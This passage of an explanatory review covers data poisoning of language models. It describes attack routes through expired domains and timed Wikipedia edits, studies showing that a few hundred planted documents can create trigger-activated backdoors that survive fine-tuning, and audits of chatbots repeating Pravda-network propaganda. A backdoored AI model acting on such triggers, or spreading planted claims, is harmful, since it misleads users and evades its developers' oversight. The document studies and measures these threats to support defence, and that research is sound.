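They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one match, a domain that now returned an advertisement. They found none in a sample of altered domains from a much larger dataset. This is good evidence that no one had abused those two datasets on a large scale, but it doesn't cover the other eight datasets or anything that has happened since.

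The figures do not apply to text corpora built from Common Crawl. The archive stores the pages themselves, so a new owner can change what later crawls collect but not the copies already stored.

The other route was a timed edit to Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but used records of past edits to estimate how often such an edit could still be present when a snapshot captured the article. They estimated that this could happen for 6.5% of articles in the English edition and for 0.95% to 25.3% in other languages, with a median of 8.2%. Like HALFLIFE's 0.13%, these percentages show what would be possible if someone tried everywhere. The researchers expected blocked accounts and limits on editing to prevent anything on that scale.

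The effect on a corpus depends on how much of it comes from Wikipedia. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, noted that Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for an earlier Olmo model. Multiplying this by 6.5%, they estimated that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone. In Dolma 3's training mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of tokens, so the same calculation gives about 0.003%, roughly a hundredth of the earlier figure.

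Six of the datasets have gained cryptographic hashes since the study, and the most widely used download tool can check them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it no longer matches if the file changes. The three datasets from 2023 did not include hashes, even though they came out after the first version of the study.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Many of the others had probably just changed size or format.

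For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested capturing articles in random order, or delaying a snapshot's release while editors correct it. They calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism reverted in time from 50% to 90%. Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no trusted earlier version to compare with and no editors to revert bad changes, and because an ordinary web page can change completely for legitimate reasons.

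### Why a few hundred documents may matter

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of training data that an attacker controls. If poisoning required a fixed percentage, large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Here, the trigger was a certain phrase and the intended behaviour was producing gibberish.

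The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the effect was about equally strong. Souly and colleagues concluded that the number of documents matters much more than their share of the training data.

This makes a low prevalence less reassuring. Dolma 3's training mix has 3.87 billion documents, so 250 of them would be about 0.065 per million, less than a hundredth of the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in Common Crawl. By the rule of three, researchers would have to read about 46 million random documents and find nothing before they could rule out a rate that low.

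This doesn't mean that the instructions already in Common Crawl are poisoning models. The 250 documents all taught the same response to the same phrase. The instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found come from many people with different aims, and most are meant to take effect when an AI system reads the page, not after training. A model might learn very little from such a mixture.

The documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of a simulated comment in HALFLIFE, so 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much planted text. Dolma 3's training mix is about 23 times larger than the largest dataset in the experiment, so applying the result to it is an extrapolation.

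Souly and colleagues list further limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones might need more documents. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened as training continued on clean text. They also put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not measure how many would survive a real pipeline.

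### What remains after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers before releasing it. Graf and colleagues tested whether the effect of planted comments survives this step. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3. They added passages to this text that favoured one company over a competitor, using three pairs of companies. The passages made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens.

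The researchers then gave each model pairs of statements that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded which statement the model assigned a higher probability. Models trained on clean text chose the favoured company slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that rate.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% planted | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% planted | After fine-tuning, 0.001% planted | After fine-tuning, 0.1% planted |
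|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

When planted text made up 0.001% of the training text, its effect before fine-tuning grew with model size. The larger models trained on more text, so the same share meant more planted passages, with the largest model training on about 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest. This fits the conclusion by Souly and colleagues that the amount of planted text matters more than its share, although larger models may also learn more from each passage.

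Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest about 14%. Most of the planted passages had labels marking them as dialogue. When the researchers removed the labels, which made the text more like an ordinary comment, the largest model showed no effect after fine-tuning. They tested only 20 statements for each pair of companies, so differences of one to three points could be due to chance.

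Zhang and colleagues found more lasting effects. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% planted text, then fine-tuned them to be helpful and safe. The models still produced gibberish after a trigger, revealed text from their instructions, and preferred certain products or false facts. Fine-tuning removed only the fourth effect they tested, which was meant to make models answer harmful requests. The gibberish effect lasted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were planted.

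The two studies' results conflict most directly on preferences between companies, because Graf and colleagues took that test from Zhang and colleagues. The teams fine-tuned on different data, which may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues also trained their models on only about 5% of the data used for a full Olmo model, and found no clear relationship between model size and most of the effects.

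In a later paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted text in 0.1% of the training data. They found that a harmful behaviour activated by a trigger survived a full course of later training on clean data. It survived more strongly in larger models, contrary to Graf and colleagues' results on model size. The models in the later paper had at most 4 billion parameters, so it is uncertain which pattern would hold for the much larger models that companies release. All of these studies also assumed that the text was already in the corpus.

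### When the share still matters

The number of documents may determine whether a backdoor works, but other kinds of damage depend on their share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted training text worsens a model's general ability to predict clean text. They used larger shares than the backdoor studies and found that the damage approximately follows a power law:

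Δ = C × εᵃ.

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, and ε is the corrupted share of the training data. C and a are estimated from the experiments. Halving the corrupted share halves Δ if a is 1 and quarters it if a is 2. Halder and colleagues found that a was not a whole number, and that both a and C changed with the size of the model and the length of training. A measurement on a small model therefore can't simply be scaled up to a larger one.

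Clean data dilutes the effect of planted text on a model's general quality. A few hundred bad documents among billions would hardly change that quality, even if they were enough to create a backdoor.

But clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples that linked a user's name with a tendency to answer in German. The model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar but clean examples with other names or none, it answered in German for 72% of prompts with the original name. The model probably learned from the clean examples that the language depended on the name. Adding unrelated clean data weakened the effect.

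The effect also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however many clean ones the researchers added. Clarke and colleagues agree with Souly and colleagues that the number matters, but show that the number alone does not predict the result. The same examples can be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another, so testing suspicious text alone could miss the danger. Their language-model experiments concern fine-tuning, for which developers usually choose the data more carefully. It is not known whether ordinary web text would have the same effect on planted text during a model's main training.

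## Searching training corpora and model answers for planted text

Researchers can search a training corpus for planted text if its developers have released it. Most commercial developers haven't released theirs, so researchers also question those developers' models and look for planted claims in the answers.

### Counting a phrase in a trillion words

Khodayari and colleagues' software read every page from beginning to end, which took four weeks. An index, built once in advance, lets software find a phrase without rereading the whole corpus. A *suffix array*, for example, lists every position in a corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For "the cat saw the dog", the entries begin "cat saw", "dog", "saw the", "the cat" and "the dog". All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the software can count them by finding the first and the last. It finds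 each by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 40 steps for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

In 2023, Elazar and colleagues released *What's In My Big Data?*, an early set of tools for inspecting corpora. Dolma's developers used the tools to list the corpus's most common sources and to check whether test questions had leaked into the training text. *Dolma* reports that Google's patent site supplied the most tokens and that the corpus contained over 90% of several standard test sets. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that uses suffix arrays to count a phrase of any length in Dolma and retrieve the documents that contain it.

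Indexes of this kind can be larger than the corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed version that needs only 7% of the space of a standard suffix array. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes an index designed for speed. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text with 1.4 trillion tokens. The system keeps a thinned-out copy of the sorted list in memory, so an exact search reads the disk only once, and 95% of exact searches finish within 0.34 milliseconds.

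Their tool also finds near matches, in which some words differ, are missing or have been added. It represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. It then builds variants of the phrase one word at a time and drops any that don't occur in the corpus. These searches take less than 0.3 seconds in 95% of cases, and they found leaked test questions that exact searches missed.

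### What open corpora contain

Exact searches for all 3,963 phrases on Khodayari and colleagues' list would take less than two seconds at the speed Yoneda and colleagues measured. Yet nobody appears to have published a count of prompt-injection phrases, or of known poison strings, in FineWeb, Dolma or a similar corpus. Checking the matches would take much longer than finding them, because many would probably be harmless text such as security tutorials. Quality filters may favour such text if it is well written.

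Researchers have published counts for state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, examined the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared it with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from a Communist Party study app. As they explain in *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, they split each document into overlapping five-word sequences and measured how similar two documents' sequences were. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure is

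similarity = k / √(n₁ × n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and k is the number they share. The researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents of equal length must therefore share at least a fifth of their sequences. A page that reprints a whole article can still fall below 0.2 if it is more than 25 times as long as the article.

The search found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain political meetings. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news domains, so a search by domain would have missed most of them. Overlap alone doesn't show who copied whom, but human readers generally agreed that copying had taken place.

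In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for the domains of state media websites. They found 118 million articles, or 58 million after removing copies repeated across crawls. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with government-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. State media supplied between 0.2% and 0.6% of English pages in each crawl, but 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur ones.

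Within English state media, the share of pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of the total. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 mainly to independent publishers starting to refuse crawlers. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, although some outlets' status had changed. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

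Governments produced these articles for people, so neither study counted text planted for AI systems. Waight and colleagues think the articles' influence on models has so far been unintentional.

### Why phrase searches miss false claims

A false claim about a politician or a company can use the same words as a true one, and its author can reword or translate it freely. Li and colleagues quote a Russian outlet saying that Crimea "rejoined" Russia and a Ukrainian outlet saying that Russia "annexed" it. The outlets express their disagreement through the choice of verb, and both verbs are common in ordinary news.

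Near-match searches help find reworded text, but they can't separate true statements from false ones. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62 on Yoneda and colleagues' similarity scale, although they describe different results. A search for a known falsehood will also find fact-checks that repeat it to refute it. Waight and colleagues avoided this problem because they were looking for copies of articles they already had, whatever those articles said.

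Outsiders can't index a closed corpus because they don't have the text. Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by testing whether commercial models had memorised state-coordinated articles. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases that were typical of these articles and rare elsewhere, then checked whether the models produced the rest. The models did so for 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web text.

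This is good evidence that the phrases were in the models' training data, because a model is unlikely to guess ten exact words by chance. It doesn't show how many copies there were or which websites they came from. A model may also have been trained on a phrase without memorising it, so a failure to complete the phrase isn't evidence that the corpus lacked it.

### The Pravda network

Most audits of planted claims in model answers concern a group of pro-Kremlin websites called the Pravda network, which is separate from the older news site Pravda.ru. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By early 2025 the network had about 150 sites in dozens of languages. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

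NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, argued in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network is aimed at AI rather than human readers. Its main evidence is that the network publishes a lot but has few readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Two of the network's English-language sites had only about 1,000 visitors a month each, and the network's social media accounts had a few dozen followers on average. Viginum also found that the network used search engine optimization, which would help chatbots find its pages.

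NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The network has published Dougan's false stories, but his speech doesn't show that its operators shared this aim. There is stronger evidence of intent for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, a contractor under Western sanctions. Bloomberg obtained 73 of the agency's internal documents. According to InternetUA's *Russia is mass-producing propaganda sites to manipulate AI* (2026, in Ukrainian), the documents describe plans for websites that would influence chatbots as well as search results, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany.

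There are other explanations for the Pravda network's odd profile. It started in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so its founders probably didn't have chatbots in mind, although its purpose may have changed. Search engine optimization can also attract human readers, and a site with few readers may just be unsuccessful. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues note that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. They also argue that a network designed to exploit gaps in news coverage would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas this one translates almost everything.

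The volume of output and the search optimization fit both readings. An AI audience has become more plausible since the leak showed that a Russian contractor planned such a project, but no published document states the purpose of the Pravda network itself.

### Two audits with different answers

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. For each claim, its analysts wrote a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation. Seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They adapted five questions from NewsGuard, wrote three about widely debunked claims and based five on very specific stories from Pravda sites. To allow for random variation, they asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

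| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeat a claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers that link to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The chatbots in NewsGuard's audit repeated the claims as true nearly seven times as often as those in the other audit, but linked to the network only one and a half times as often.

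The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", a question based on the false claim that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, and none of the 32 answers linked to a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

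NewsGuard didn't publish separate rates for its three styles of prompt, but another audit shows how much style can matter. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots in five languages. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to requests that demanded support for a fixed opinion. If NewsGuard's rates varied in the same proportions, its rate for neutral questions would be about 21%.

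Differences in scoring explain part of the remaining gap. Alyukov and colleagues found 20 answers that linked to Pravda and called the claim unverified or described conflicting reports, without confirming it. NewsGuard might have counted these as repeating the claim with a caveat. Counting them that way would raise the 5% to about 10%.

These rough adjustments reduce the gap from nearly sevenfold to about twofold. The choice of claims and chatbots could account for the rest, as could the seven weeks between the audits. NewsGuard's report drew wide attention to its examples, so the chatbots may have found more fact-checks in April. UTS (2025), an Australian university, published a small retest that November in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checks.

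### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only the sites that invented or spread the story. In their audit, the links followed this pattern:

| Type of question | Answers | Links to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
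| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The 416 answers provide less evidence than 416 independent answers would, because a chatbot tends to answer a repeated question similarly. All 34 links came from five of the 52 combinations of question and chatbot. Copilot supplied 28 of them, and for three questions it linked to Pravda in all eight attempts. The pattern fits the explanation, but most of the links come from Copilot's answers to four questions.

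Deliberate planting can also create a data void, when someone invents a story that no reliable outlet has covered and publishes it on many sites. Alyukov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely here, because the network doesn't concentrate on obscure subjects. In Lawfare, NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi attributes some failures to the accidental effect of widely copied stories and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

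An audit limited to data voids found much higher rates. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. These figures include answers that named the source or expressed doubt. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

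The 70% rate and Alyukov and colleagues' 5% rate are both based on questions that researchers selected, so they don't show how often ordinary users receive planted claims. Estimating that would require a sample of real users' questions. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies could publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

### Comparing audits over time

Results from NewsGuard's regular chatbot audits can vary with the month's news. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a fail rate, the combined share of false claims and non-answers, of 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. The claims tested changed every month, so these figures don't show that chatbots improved by 15 points.

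Whether chatbots improved over a longer period depends on the measure. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The Decoder reports that non-answers fell from 31% to zero over the same year, so the fail rate, which counts both false claims and non-answers, fell from 49% to 35%. Among questions the chatbots did answer, the share with false claims rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the near doubling in the report's title.

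NewsGuard blames the rise on live web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposes them to unreliable sites. This is plausible, though the chatbots and the claims had also changed.

Later audits used other claims and scoring rules. The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about stories from a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *AI reproduces Russian fakes* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. Language may also affect the results. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, whereas Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English.

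A rate for chatbots alone also doesn't show whether people would do better without them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, compared chatbots with ordinary web search and concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well.

### Training or live search

When a chatbot repeats a planted claim, its answer looks the same whether it learned the claim in training, found it through a search just before answering, accepted a false assumption in the question, or made up something that happens to match.

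An article's date can sometimes show whether a chatbot found it by searching or learned it in training. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit, published on March 6, 2025, cited a Pravda article from February 20 about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. Developers need months to train and release a model, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article by searching. NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million Pravda articles were "now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, but its audit identified links to only 92 articles and didn't examine any training data.

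Links are evidence of live search, so their absence can't rule out an effect of training. Alyukov and colleagues expected that if the network had succeeded in influencing training data, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. But a model that learned a claim in training could repeat it without a link. In their audit, Gemini never linked to a Pravda site, yet it gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims. Their results are good evidence against widespread use of Pravda pages in live search, at least for these questions, but weak evidence about training.

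Counting links can also miss sources that a chatbot used. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI's researchers had to read the answers to work out where the claims came from.

Turning off web search isolates what a model has learned. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a test in which the Institute of the Estonian Language did this, asking 60 models 75 questions about Russian propaganda. Anthropic's Claude models scored best, but another Claude model graded the answers, which may have favoured them, although human experts checked its grades. The test measures how well a model rejects propaganda, so a low score could result from weak safety training as easily as from planted text.

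Waight and colleagues tested the effect of training directly by further training Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on different sets of Chinese documents. Nearly 80% of the time, the model trained on 6,400 government-scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, so the result wasn't due simply to training on Chinese news. However, the documents came at the end of training, where they may have more influence than the same number scattered through a full corpus.

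Li and colleagues tested live retrieval by asking four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, with and without articles from state media. The models stayed the same, so training couldn't explain the differences. Retrieving a country's state media shifted answers towards that country's claims. It reduced agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 combinations of model and retrieval method and increased it in 2. Both training and retrieval can therefore affect answers under controlled conditions, but neither experiment used Pravda articles or a commercial chatbot's own search system.

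No one appears to have published a count of Pravda articles in an open corpus either. Some developers have removed such articles as a precaution. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports excluding the network's domains, along with other sites under EU sanctions, from the training data for a multilingual model.

GDI came closer to separating the routes in a working chatbot. It asked Claude 34 questions, then repeated them with 191 sites linked to hostile states blocked from its search results. The sites appeared in the results for 30 questions without the block and 1 with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If blocking makes little difference, the model may have learned the claims in training, but it could also have found them on other websites. NewsGuard warned of the second possibility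 in 2025, because the Pravda network republishes stories that remain available from their original sources.
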